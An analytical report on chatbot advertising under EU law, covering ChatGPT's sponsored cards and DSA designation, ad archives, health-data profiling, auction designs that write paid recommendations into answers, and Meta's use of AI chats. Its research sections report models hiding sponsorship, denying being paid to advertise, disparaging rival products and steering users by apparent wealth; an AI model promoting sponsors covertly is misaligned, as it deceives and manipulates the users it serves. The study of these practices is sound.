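On the same day, the Commission made commitments by TikTok legally binding. TikTok promised to publish the full content of advertisements as they appear in users' feeds, to add new information within 24 hours and to show the targeting criteria that advertisers had selected. Briefs and templates never appear in feeds, so this wording supports reading it as a requirement to keep the finished versions. But the commitments bind only TikTok, and "targeting criteria" would again leave out data used only to write the text.

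The think tank interface recommends leaving archives out of the voluntary codes of conduct for online advertising and building on the political advertising rules instead. For generated versions, the Commission could act more quickly by issuing guidelines under Article 39(3) on the structure, organisation and functions of these archives, after consulting researchers and the public. It could use them to recommend that platforms group versions by campaign and publish samples that allow comparisons between groups. It could also encourage platforms to record which data the model used to write each text, although a binding duty would probably require a change in the law.

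## Sponsored cards in ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT has carried advertisements in the EU since August 2026. The European Commission classifies it as a search engine, unlike Facebook and Instagram, and the Digital Services Act's ban on advertising based on sensitive data mentions only online platforms. The ads are labelled cards with fixed text beneath ChatGPT's answers, but the user's private conversation with the language model determines which card appears.

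### How a card reaches a conversation

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 European countries, which began on 24 August. A week later, the company let European businesses buy sponsored cards directly through a self-service tool. By then its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

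A card has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. Only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see cards. Free users can avoid them by accepting a lower message limit and losing tools such as image generation.

Advertisers supply "context hints", which are descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords where a product may be relevant, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. A luggage shop might write "planning a short trip with only hand luggage". The hints guide the matching, but they do not let advertisers choose conversations directly or guarantee that a card will appear in any particular one. The system also considers the card's text, the page it links to, and the context and intent of the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*,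 reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auctions.

OpenAI uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a common version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a hotel bids €4 per click and scores 0.5 for relevance, while the luggage shop bids €3 and scores 0.8. The shop wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays €2.50 per click, because €2.50 times 0.8 equals the hotel's 2.0. The user's words therefore affect which cards are eligible, which advertiser wins and what it pays.

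In some countries the system can also use a person's past chats, the facts saved about them in ChatGPT's "memory", and the advertisements they have hidden or clicked. OpenAI did not initially offer this personalisation in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or in Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that will ask users whether they want personalisation. If they decline, the system still uses the topic of the current conversation and a few other signals, such as general location and device type.

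Advertisers do not receive the conversations. OpenAI gives them totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

### What OpenAI excludes and promises

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026, updated 20 November) bars cards from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also bars them from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious financial hardship, or that involve political campaigning or persuasion. However, "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible."

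The policy also bans political advertisements and, outside the United States, most advertisements for healthcare and medicine. It may allow advertisements for fitness equipment and widely sold food supplements if the advertiser makes no medical claims.

OpenAI does not show cards to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. It uses the age people give and also predicts age from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. This policy is stricter than Article 28(2) of the DSA, which bans only advertisements based on profiling a minor. But people can use ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI says the advertisements shown to logged-out users are suitable for all ages. A 15-year-old without an account might therefore still see a card.

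OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. The advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, which by default has no access to the card below its answer. A user who wants to discuss a card can share it with the model by selecting "Ask ChatGPT".

The promise covers only the effect of advertisements on answers. An answer can still affect which advertisement appears, because OpenAI lists the model's replies among the information it may use for personalised cards. If ChatGPT recommends travelling with hand luggage, a shop's card for a small suitcase may follow. The shop has not paid for the recommendation but benefits from appearing immediately below it.

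### The designation as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, over three times the threshold of 45 million. Until then the category included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

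Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can search the web, but it usually returns a written answer with some links instead of a ranked list. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for a functional interpretation that would treat such a chatbot as a search engine. The European Commission reached the same result in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, which calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can search the web to do so. A Commission source had told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*).

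Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million are users of the search function. Many conversations involve no web search, and the designation does not appear to distinguish these from conversations that do. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess the chat function's risks too.

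OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, and the assessment must cover its advertising system. It must also pay for annual independent audits, give vetted researchers access to data and publish an archive of its advertisements under Article 39. The DSA applies only in the 27 EU member states, so users in Norway, one of the 31 countries, see cards without this protection.

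### Rules that name only platforms

The DSA's advertising provisions do not all apply to the same companies:

| Provision | What it does | Does it name search engines? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(r) | Defines an advertisement | No, only information that an online platform presents for payment |
| Article 26(1) | Requires a label, the advertiser's identity and an explanation | No |
| Article 26(3) | Bans advertisements based on profiling with special-category data | No |
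| Article 28(2) | Bans advertisements based on profiling a minor | No |
| Article 39 | Requires a public archive of advertisements | Yes, very large ones |

Read literally, the DSA requires a company that runs only a search engine to archive its advertisements, but its ban on targeting advertisements by profiling people's health does not apply to that company. TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* notes that the ban may not cover ChatGPT for this reason. Data-protection law would still apply, and it sets its own conditions for using health data.

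Read literally, the definition of an advertisement covers only what an online platform presents, which would leave a search engine with nothing to put in the archive that Article 39 requires. Legislators cannot have intended that, so courts would have to read the definition more broadly, at least for Article 39.

A lawyer could use the same reasoning to extend Article 26(3). The ban's purpose applies at least as strongly to a chatbot, which may learn more about people's illnesses, beliefs or sexuality than a social network does. It would also be strange if a medium-sized discussion forum had to obey the ban while a service with 159.1 million EU users did not.

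But a broad definition is not enough to extend the ban to search engines. Article 39 names search engines, so reading the definition broadly gives effect to words that are already there. Article 26(3) does not name them, so a court would have to add a group of companies to a prohibition that can lead to large fines. Article 24, in the same section of the DSA as Articles 26 and 28, sets duties for both platforms and search engines, so the legislators evidently knew how to include search engines in that section when they wanted to. The literal reading is therefore stronger, even though its result is hard to justify.

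PPC Land takes the opposite view, that Articles 26, 28 and 39 apply once the Commission designates a service. It does not explain how Articles 26 and 28 would apply to a search engine. Designation can't trigger those two articles, because they already apply to online platforms far below the designation threshold, except small companies. PPC Land could still be right that all three would apply to ChatGPT if it is an online platform as well as a search engine.

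The Commission's announcement gives little support for that. In it, the Commission states that Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT were already subject to the general obligations for "online platforms and search engines under the DSA, respectively". The word "respectively" suggests that the Commission puts ChatGPT under the rules for search engines only, although one word in a press release is weak evidence.

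The gap already exists for Google Search and Bing, which have been very large search engines since 2023. It matters more for a chatbot because, as TNW points out, people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would largely close the gap.

### Whether ChatGPT is also a platform

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. The Commission uses "hybrid" differently, to mean a chatbot that can search the web.

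The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information that users provide and ask it to store. Some researchers have argued that a chatbot does not fit this definition because the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users write the prompts, and that a conversation can continue only if ChatGPT stores them. They conclude that users implicitly ask for storage, even if they mainly want the answer.

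To count as an online platform, a service must also spread its users' information to the public, and private prompts do not meet that condition. A user can share a conversation through a link, but other people cannot find it in a public directory. Custom GPTs come closer. A paying user can make a custom GPT, such as a Spanish grammar tutor, by adding instructions or documents to ChatGPT, and can publish it in a searchable collection open to any registered user. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs usually make ChatGPT a platform, regardless of how many people use them.

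They want OpenAI to assess the risks of both parts of the service. If their classification is correct, the advertising bans could also apply, but how much of ChatGPT they would cover depends on whether the law treats it as one service or several.

Articles 26 and 28 cover every sponsored card if the law treats ChatGPT as one service, because OpenAI is then the provider of an online platform. If the law treats ChatGPT's functions separately, the articles cover only cards that appear when someone uses a public custom GPT. The Commission has separated functions before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging, and PPC Land reports that it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers. Under that approach, the bans in Articles 26 and 28 would not cover the ordinary private conversations in which people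 are most likely to mention an illness.

OpenAI would have another defence, because the DSA's definition of an online platform excludes public sharing that is only a minor feature of another service and cannot work without it. Custom GPTs cannot work without ChatGPT, so the dispute would be about whether they are minor. The number of people who use them is not public. The hybrid argument is a reasonable response to the literal reading, but on its own it probably would not extend the bans to most sponsored cards.

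Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI must include its advertising system in its risk assessment, so the Commission could act less directly by asking what the company does to prevent the system from exploiting sensitive remarks. This would be more flexible than a ban. OpenAI could propose its own measures, and the Commission would have to show that they were inadequate.

### A card in a conversation that mentions an illness

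Even if Article 26(3) covers ChatGPT, it bans only advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. OpenAI's sponsored cards in Europe depend mainly on the current conversation, which seems to make them contextual advertising.

A woman might ask ChatGPT to plan four days in Lisbon and mention in her third message that she has Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease, and wants a private bathroom. The main subject is still the trip, so OpenAI might treat the disease as a passing reference and allow ads. A sponsored card for a holiday-flat rental company could then appear below the next answer.

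The card is contextual in the usual sense if the system chose it because she was going to Lisbon. But if the system ranked flats above hostels because of her disease, it used health data to predict what she would want, which is profiling under the GDPR, even though the card would look the same.

OpenAI could argue that its system evaluates a conversation rather than a person. Someone who asks about Crohn's disease may be a student or asking for a friend. The company could add that the system needs no stored profile and can choose a card from scratch in the next conversation.

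This argument is convincing for a general question about the disease but much weaker for the woman's request, because she has said that she is ill and her account makes her identifiable. The definition of profiling also does not require a company to keep the result, and an inference that lasts a few seconds can still determine which advertisement she sees.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, finds a similar problem in another part of the DSA, which requires very large services that recommend content to offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling, so users would need a way to turn it off. But even with memory off, ChatGPT bases its answers on everything the user has said in the session, which may include their job, health, location and politics,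 so the answers can still be tailored to that person.

A practical test would be to rerun the auction without the woman's remark about her disease. If the same card wins, the remark probably made no difference. If a hostel wins instead, the system relied on her health. OpenAI could do this with a sample of conversations, and its auditors could check the results. The test would need care, because small changes in wording can alter a language model's output for reasons unrelated to health.

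OpenAI could also remove sensitive remarks before the advertising system processes a conversation. Both this and keeping cards out of conversations about illness require software to recognise when someone has mentioned an illness, so it must process health data to protect the user. Article 26(3) would not obviously forbid this, since it bans presenting advertisements based on such profiling, not withholding them. Data-protection law would still require a valid reason for the processing.

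Personalisation would make it harder to call the cards contextual. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* describes how a chatbot could use the conversation to identify a broad area of interest, then rank advertisements using data about the user's behaviour. The Lisbon trip would make travel advertisements eligible, and the woman's earlier chats might determine which one she sees. OpenAI's rule about where cards can appear would not be enough to prevent this; the company would also have to keep sensitive facts from earlier conversations out of the ranking.

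### Whether the archive must include context hints

Article 39 clearly applies to ChatGPT, so from January 2027 researchers should be able to search its sponsored cards. Because the text of a card is fixed, OpenAI can publish the same text that users saw, but explaining where the card appeared is difficult.

If an advertiser intended to reach "one or more particular groups of recipients", the archive must include the main parameters used for that purpose. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that context hints should count as such parameters. Publishing them would reveal whether a company had asked for its ads to appear when people describe their symptoms or a family conflict. She expects OpenAI to object that hints describe conversations rather than groups of people, and wants the Commission to settle this in guidelines.

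OpenAI's guidance gives this view some support. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT ads add exclusions, but targeting controls still lag* reports that OpenAI says context hints are not "audience-targeting rules" and do not guarantee that a card will reach a particular audience. An advertiser that writes "hand luggage" as a hint may want its card to appear only where luggage is relevant.

But the same guidance invites advertisers to describe whom a product helps. A hint such as "new parents who sleep badly" plainly identifies a group of people. "Conversations about sleeping badly with a new baby" would reach almost the same people, and it would be odd if an advertiser could avoid disclosure by rewording the hint. Article 39 also depends on whom the advertiser intended to reach, so it matters little that delivery is uncertain.

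The objection is more convincing for a hint like "coffee machines". People who discuss coffee machines are a group in a trivial sense, but if that were enough, every contextual advertisement would be aimed at a particular group. The words "specifically" and "particular" in Article 39 suggest something narrower. A possible test is whether the hint describes a product or a person's circumstances, but someone would then have to classify a very large number of hints.

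Publishing all the hints would be simpler and would not expose any user, because advertisers write them without seeing the conversations. Advertisers might object that the hints reveal their strategy, but very large platforms already have to publish targeting parameters. The industry has also accepted that context can be worth disclosing. According to PPC Land, the December 2025 version of IAB Europe's transparency guidelines includes contextual advertising without personalisation among its targeting parameters.

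Olaizola Rosenblat's interpretation is therefore sensible, but Article 39 does not clearly require it for every hint. Commission guidelines would help, although they would not bind a court.

Other controls fit Article 39 more easily. Some advertisers can supply "negative phrases" to keep their cards out of certain conversations, and the archive must include the main parameters used to exclude particular groups. An advertiser that excluded conversations mentioning wheelchairs would raise a concern about discrimination. OpenAI has also introduced geographical targeting and "custom audiences". On other advertising services, a custom audience is often a list of existing customers that the advertiser uploads. If OpenAI offers these controls in the EU, they select groups of recipients in the ordinary sense.

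Even a complete list of hints would show researchers only what advertisers asked for. Suppose a company that sells a sleep app writes the hint "help with falling asleep". If people click the card most often while discussing a divorce, the matching system might start showing it in those conversations, but the hint in the archive would still mention only sleep. OpenAI's policy is meant to exclude such conversations when they reveal distress, but a filter can miss some.

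OpenAI could address this by publishing the broad subjects of the conversations in which each card appeared. According to Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, OpenAI already shows businesses the common themes of conversations that include unpaid citations of their websites, but not individual prompts or chats. If 20% of the sleep app's cards appeared in conversations about relationships, a researcher would know to investigate. OpenAI would have to leave out very small categories, since a rare subject combined with a date and a place might identify someone.

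### Cards that open a conversation with the seller

OpenAI has begun to move beyond fixed cards. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, dated 16 September 2026, it announced a test of "Sponsored Agents". A user who clicks a card can talk to a chatbot that represents the advertiser, without leaving ChatGPT. The furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*, which describes a button with text such as "Chat with us". In October OpenAI introduced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, but those ads still use prepared pictures and text.

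A sponsored agent generates its messages individually. The business supplies instructions and a product list, and OpenAI builds the agent from them. A user might explain that she has a small flat, a bad back and €600 to spend, and the agent could use all three facts to recommend a sofa. This doesn't break OpenAI's promise about answers, because the conversation with the sponsored agent is a separate chat. But the advertising now includes persuasion that depends on what the user says.

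The distinction between choosing a card and composing a message also affects how the rules on sensitive data apply. OpenAI can refuse to place a card beside a conversation about back pain, but the user may not mention her back until after she has clicked the card. If Article 26(3) applied to ChatGPT and covered the wording of advertisements as well as the choice of recipient, the agent could not profile her using this health information to promote a sofa. It would be harder to object if the agent only answered her question about firm cushions, since she had asked for that help.

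In November OpenAI added an unpaid version, which it calls a business agent, for some American businesses. According to Digiday, Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, said the agent behind the paid and unpaid versions "should be the same." A shopper who clicks a paid card could therefore receive the same advice about a sofa as one who follows an unpaid recommendation.

The DSA would treat these conversations differently if OpenAI offered both versions in the EU, because it counts only paid promotion as advertising. The sponsored conversation could qualify, since the retailer paid for the card that led to it, although OpenAI might argue that the payment covered only the card. The unpaid conversation would not be an advertisement, even if the agent followed the same instructions and promoted the sofa just as strongly.

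An archive that contained only the card would leave out most of the sponsored version's sales pitch. The retailer could not supply the rest, because OpenAI keeps the transcripts and gives businesses only themes. OpenAI would be the only company able to check whether the agent had invented a discount or steered people with bad backs towards more expensive sofas.

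## Paid recommendations written into a chatbot's answer

OpenAI keeps its sponsored cards separate from ChatGPT's answers, but another company could sell a place in the answer itself. The model could then recommend a sponsor's pushchair in the same paragraph and tone as the rest of its advice. Under EU consumer law, the main issue would be whether the user can recognise the recommendation as advertising. That does not depend on who else received it, so the dispute about audience selection does not matter here.

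### How payment gets into the text

The simplest method is for the company that runs the chatbot to tell the model what to promote, in text that the model receives along with the user's question. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a research system that works this way. A language model sorted each conversation into one of 576 topics and guessed the user's age, interests and personality from the chat. The system then picked one of ten products for that topic at random, as a stand-in for an auction, and told the model to work it subtly into the reply. When the researchers tried the system on 1,000 real requests to ChatGPT, 433 of the replies contained the product.

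An auction can also decide what goes into the text. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate auction for each paragraph or section. The system draws a winner at random, with better odds for higher bids and more relevant products, and gives the winner's advertisement to the model to use in writing that paragraph. In the sponsored-card auction, the hotel's bid came to 2.0 and the luggage shop's to 2.4 after weighting for relevance. If the odds are proportional to those numbers, the shop wins about 55% of the paragraphs and the hotel about 45%, so a long answer could promote both.

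*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an auction over each token (a word or part of a word). Each advertiser has its own language model, and a higher bid gives that model more influence over the next token. In a simple version, a resort that bids €2 has twice the weight of an airline that bids €1. If the resort's model gives the word "beach" a probability of 60% and the airline's gives it 30%, the combined probability is 50%.

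Paid recommendations can also enter an answer through the documents that many chatbots look up before they respond, because the company can favour sources whose owners pay. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) tries to limit the damage by making advertisements compete with unpaid sources such as Wikipedia pages. An advertisement is included only if it increases the total benefit, as calculated by the designers.

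All of these are research prototypes, and they differ in how precisely a label could mark the advertising. After a paragraph auction, the company knows which paragraph was sponsored. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a token auction, the bids may have affected every word. Only a label on the whole answer would be accurate in that case. Training can also remove the visible boundary between advertisement and answer. In *LLM-Auction* (2025), an ordinary model tended to add advertisements at the end, but after training it worked them into the text and gave higher bidders more prominence.

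### What companies have put into use

Commercial services have been more cautious. Mint's *Why your AI assistant is suddenly selling to you* reports that Amazon lets brands sponsor replies from its shopping assistant, Rufus. The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* reports that Microsoft has run contextual advertisements and sponsored content in its Copilot assistant since 2023, and that the search company Perplexity began testing advertisements in the United States in 2024. Google has tested them in its AI search features. These advertisements appear during a conversation, but neither report shows that a sponsor's claims become part of the model's own advice. In January 2026 Heineking and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet deployed advertising inside the responses.

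Paid content already reaches models through the tools they use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets an AI agent call outside services, such as a shop's product search. The service returns its results to the model, which selects what to include in its answer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP services in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. In test queries, 226 returned advertisements.

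Only 9.3% of those advertisements carried an explicit label. The researchers also checked whether each one named the advertiser, explained why it appeared, stated the commercial relationship and stood apart from unpaid results. They found that 42.2% had no label and did none of these things. Most of the advertisements they could trace were links that earn the service's operator a commission. The company behind the chatbot may receive none of that money and may not know about it. The researchers measured only what reaches the model, so it is unknown how many of these advertisements users see or how many labels remain in the chatbot's answers.

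### What people noticed and chose

Tang and colleagues say they were the first to test personalised chatbot advertising in an experiment. They published the results again in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. They had 179 Americans use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some participants saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw ones with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply.

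In each group that received advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only a handful clicked it. Participants who used the stronger model, GPT-4o, rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements, partly because some mistook the links for references. The label lowered those ratings. Some participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising, and one reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no.

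That experiment did not measure purchases, and it used nearly eight advertising mentions per conversation, probably far more than a company would. The best evidence on choices comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, two of whom also worked on the GPT-4 debate experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books on offer as "sponsored", so on average those books were no better than the others.

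About 400 people tried each of five versions of the shop. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
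| Chatbot with sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choices would have given sponsored books a share of about 20%. That share changed little when a chatbot replaced the search engine, but it more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade.

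The warning and labels together cut that share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a rise of about one point to a fall of about twelve, so the result doesn't prove that labels are useless. The researchers also tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, on different people, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. The low detection score in the labelled version may partly reflect the wording of the question, since someone can see that a book is sponsored without concluding that the chatbot's description of it is biased.

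The models promoted the sponsored books largely by making the others less appealing. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book, and they described the others flatly or with caveats. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more, although that is a correlation. Sponsorship labels did not change how the models argued, except that the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

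Participants did not seem to regret their choices much. Roughly a third in every group kept their book when the researchers offered a dollar instead. In the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, that share was about five percentage points lower after participants learned which books were sponsored. People might react differently after buying an expensive pushchair, but nobody has tested that.

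A label may do more to change where companies put advertisements. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations, placed the same short advertisement before the answer, at two points inside it, or after it, and collected 18,576 human judgments comparing pairs of these versions. Readers preferred an unlabeled advertisement late in the answer but a labeled one after it, where they also said they would be most likely to click on it. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that a company that has to label its advertisements loses little by moving them out of the answer, as OpenAI has done.

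### Labels that the model leaves out

In both the shopping and chat experiments, the researchers' software displayed the labels, but a company that leaves disclosure to the model may get none. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as flight-booking assistants, instructing them to give priority to certain airlines but not instructing them to hide the sponsorship. Eighteen of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight in most of their trials, even though another flight cost little more than half as much. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Companies have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may behave differently.

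Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and the user has to suspect something before making it.

Software could detect advertisements on the user's behalf. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on 44,727 chatbot answers, including 13,996 in which a model had inserted an advertisement for the research. They then tested the detectors on advertisements that were written by a different model or in a more covert or more emotional style. Programs trained to locate the exact words of the advertisement did very well and mostly still worked after these changes. Smaller programs, which would be better suited to a phone or laptop, often failed.

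This experiment had no human participants, so it did not measure what people notice or buy. Its detectors recognise promotion but not whether anyone paid for it, and an enthusiastic unpaid recommendation can look the same as a paid one. If a model promotes one book by describing its rivals without enthusiasm, the answer may contain no advertising phrase to detect.

### The EU rules on recognisable advertising

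The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers what businesses do to sell products to consumers, so it applies to advertising for pushchairs but not to election manifestos. Under Article 7(2), a business misleads consumers if it fails to identify its commercial intent and the context does not make that intent apparent. The omission must also be likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not have made otherwise.

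A chatbot company could use the book experiment in its defence, arguing that if a label barely changes what people choose, leaving it out changed nobody's choice. But the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect, and some participants gave up their book once they knew about the sponsorship. Courts also interpret the average consumer's decisions broadly, and they can find that an omission was likely to matter without a statistically significant experiment.

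The directive's blacklist avoids this argument because it bans the listed practices in all circumstances. Point 11 covers editorial content in the media that promotes a product for payment without making that clear. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving a magazine free use of photographs could count as payment.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer is "editorial content in the media". Users may trust it to be independent, as they trust a magazine's product test, and the ban protects that trust. But the answer has no editor, and a private reply to one person is not obviously "the media".

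Point 11a, which the EU added in 2019, fits better. It bans providing results for a consumer's online search query without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. A paragraph that recommends one pushchair first and at greatest length arguably ranks it above the others, even without a numbered list. A higher commission also counts as payment if it leads to a higher ranking, according to the recitals of the 2019 amendment.

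Point 11a would be harder to apply when the user was not looking for a product. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, a teacher asked for help with a cover letter and had not searched for design software, but the chatbot worked praise for the design service Canva into the letter.

The simplest rule for such cases is Article 6 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which requires a commercial communication in an online service to be clearly identifiable as one and to show clearly on whose behalf it appears. Nobody has to prove that the missing disclosure affected a purchase. The directive's definition of commercial communication includes direct and indirect promotion but excludes independent statements about a company, particularly unpaid ones, so it would cover a paid mention of Canva but not one the model made spontaneously. The rule applies even though the chatbot is free, because the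 Court of Justice has accepted that advertisers can pay for an online service instead of its users.

A chatbot company might argue that labelling is the advertiser's responsibility. In *RLvS* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive could not be used against a newspaper publisher that had printed sponsored articles without the label German law required. The chatbot company is in a weaker position, since its own model writes the recommendation and Point 11a is about the business that provides the search results. Responsibility is less clear with MCP services, because the operator might label a result correctly and the model might drop the label from its answer.

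### One answer, sentence by sentence

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her baby is due in March, she lives on the third floor without a lift, and she can spend €400 on a pushchair. The maker of the Nimbus, a fictional pushchair, pays the chatbot company to recommend it.

| Part of the answer | What the payment may have changed | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| "Without a lift, weight matters most." | The model may have picked the feature on which the Nimbus does best | Not by itself |
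| "The Nimbus weighs six kilos and folds with one hand." | The sentence promotes the product | Yes |
| "The Tern is €90 cheaper, but some parents find it hard to fold." | The model may have added the criticism to protect the Nimbus | Yes, but not an ordinary one |
| "Both fit on a bus." | Probably nothing | No |
| "With the baby due in March, it makes sense to order the Nimbus now." | The sentence promotes the product and adds urgency | Yes |
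| A link to the Nimbus shop | The company may earn a commission | Yes |

The sentence criticizing the Tern is the hardest to label. If it is there because the Nimbus's maker paid, it is part of the promotion, but a "Sponsored" mark beside it would suggest that the Tern's maker had paid. Without a mark, it would look like the independent part of the comparison.

A notice above the answer would solve this, for example "The maker of the Nimbus paid for this recommendation". It identifies the advertiser, as the E-Commerce Directive requires, and covers the comparison as well as the praise. She would also see it before the advice that weight matters most, and that advice may settle her choice before she reads a product name. The company could also mark the link and the two sentences that promote the Nimbus, so that she can tell them from the rest. The chatbot's interface should display the notice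 and the marks, because the model might omit them.

If the company used a token auction, it could keep the notice but could not mark individual sentences, because it would not know which ones the payment had affected.

### A label does not stop the tailoring

Another user asks the same chatbot about pushchairs. He lives in a house on a steep street and worries about safety, so the chatbot's answer praises the Nimbus's brakes and does not mention its weight. Both users see the same notice and can recognise the advertising. The disclosure rules in the two directives do not require the company to add that the model chose its arguments based on what each user had said.

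In the book experiment, the models related sponsored books to the participant's tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books. The pattern was nearly the same in the labelled version, where participants still chose sponsored books about twice as often as people whose chatbot described every book neutrally. Salvi and colleagues did not test personal tailoring separately from the models' other techniques, so it is unclear how much of that difference tailoring explains. The political experiments suggest that its share could be small.

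Tailoring can also affect which product a person hears about. In the flight-booking tests, Wu and colleagues included details that made users seem well off or poor. The models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to the well-off users 64.1% of the time and to the poor ones 48.6% of the time. Both groups could see an accurate "Sponsored" label without learning that the recommendation depended on how rich they seemed.

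Pouryousef and colleagues found that the advertisements in MCP results often changed with the user's request, but only 5.5% came with any explanation of why they had been selected. They propose a fuller disclosure in which each paid result carries its label, advertiser, destination and reason for selection in a form that the user's app can display regardless of what the model writes. The woman on the third floor could then find out why the Nimbus appeared in her answer, but not why her answer was about its weight while her neighbour's was about its brakes.

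## Chat history as the basis for persuasion, under data-protection law

People can learn from a label that a company paid for a recommendation, but not which of their own remarks shaped it. Those remarks are personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies can use them, even when the result is not an advertisement. Chatbot companies hold more and more of these remarks, and Meta already uses them for advertising.

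### What Meta does with conversations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts, videos and advertisements on its platforms. When it announced the change, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats with its assistant about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. At the time, more than a billion people were using the assistant each month.

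Meta exempts conversations about religion, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin and trade union membership from ad targeting, but it has not promised to exempt them from use in recommending posts and videos. WhatsApp conversations affect a person's other Meta accounts only if the person has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center. People can adjust their ad preferences, but Meta did not mention a setting that keeps conversations out of personalisation altogether.

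Meta said it was starting in "most regions", without naming countries, and hoped to offer the change everywhere soon. Press reports at the time listed the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea as exceptions, and Meta does not seem to have announced an EU launch since.

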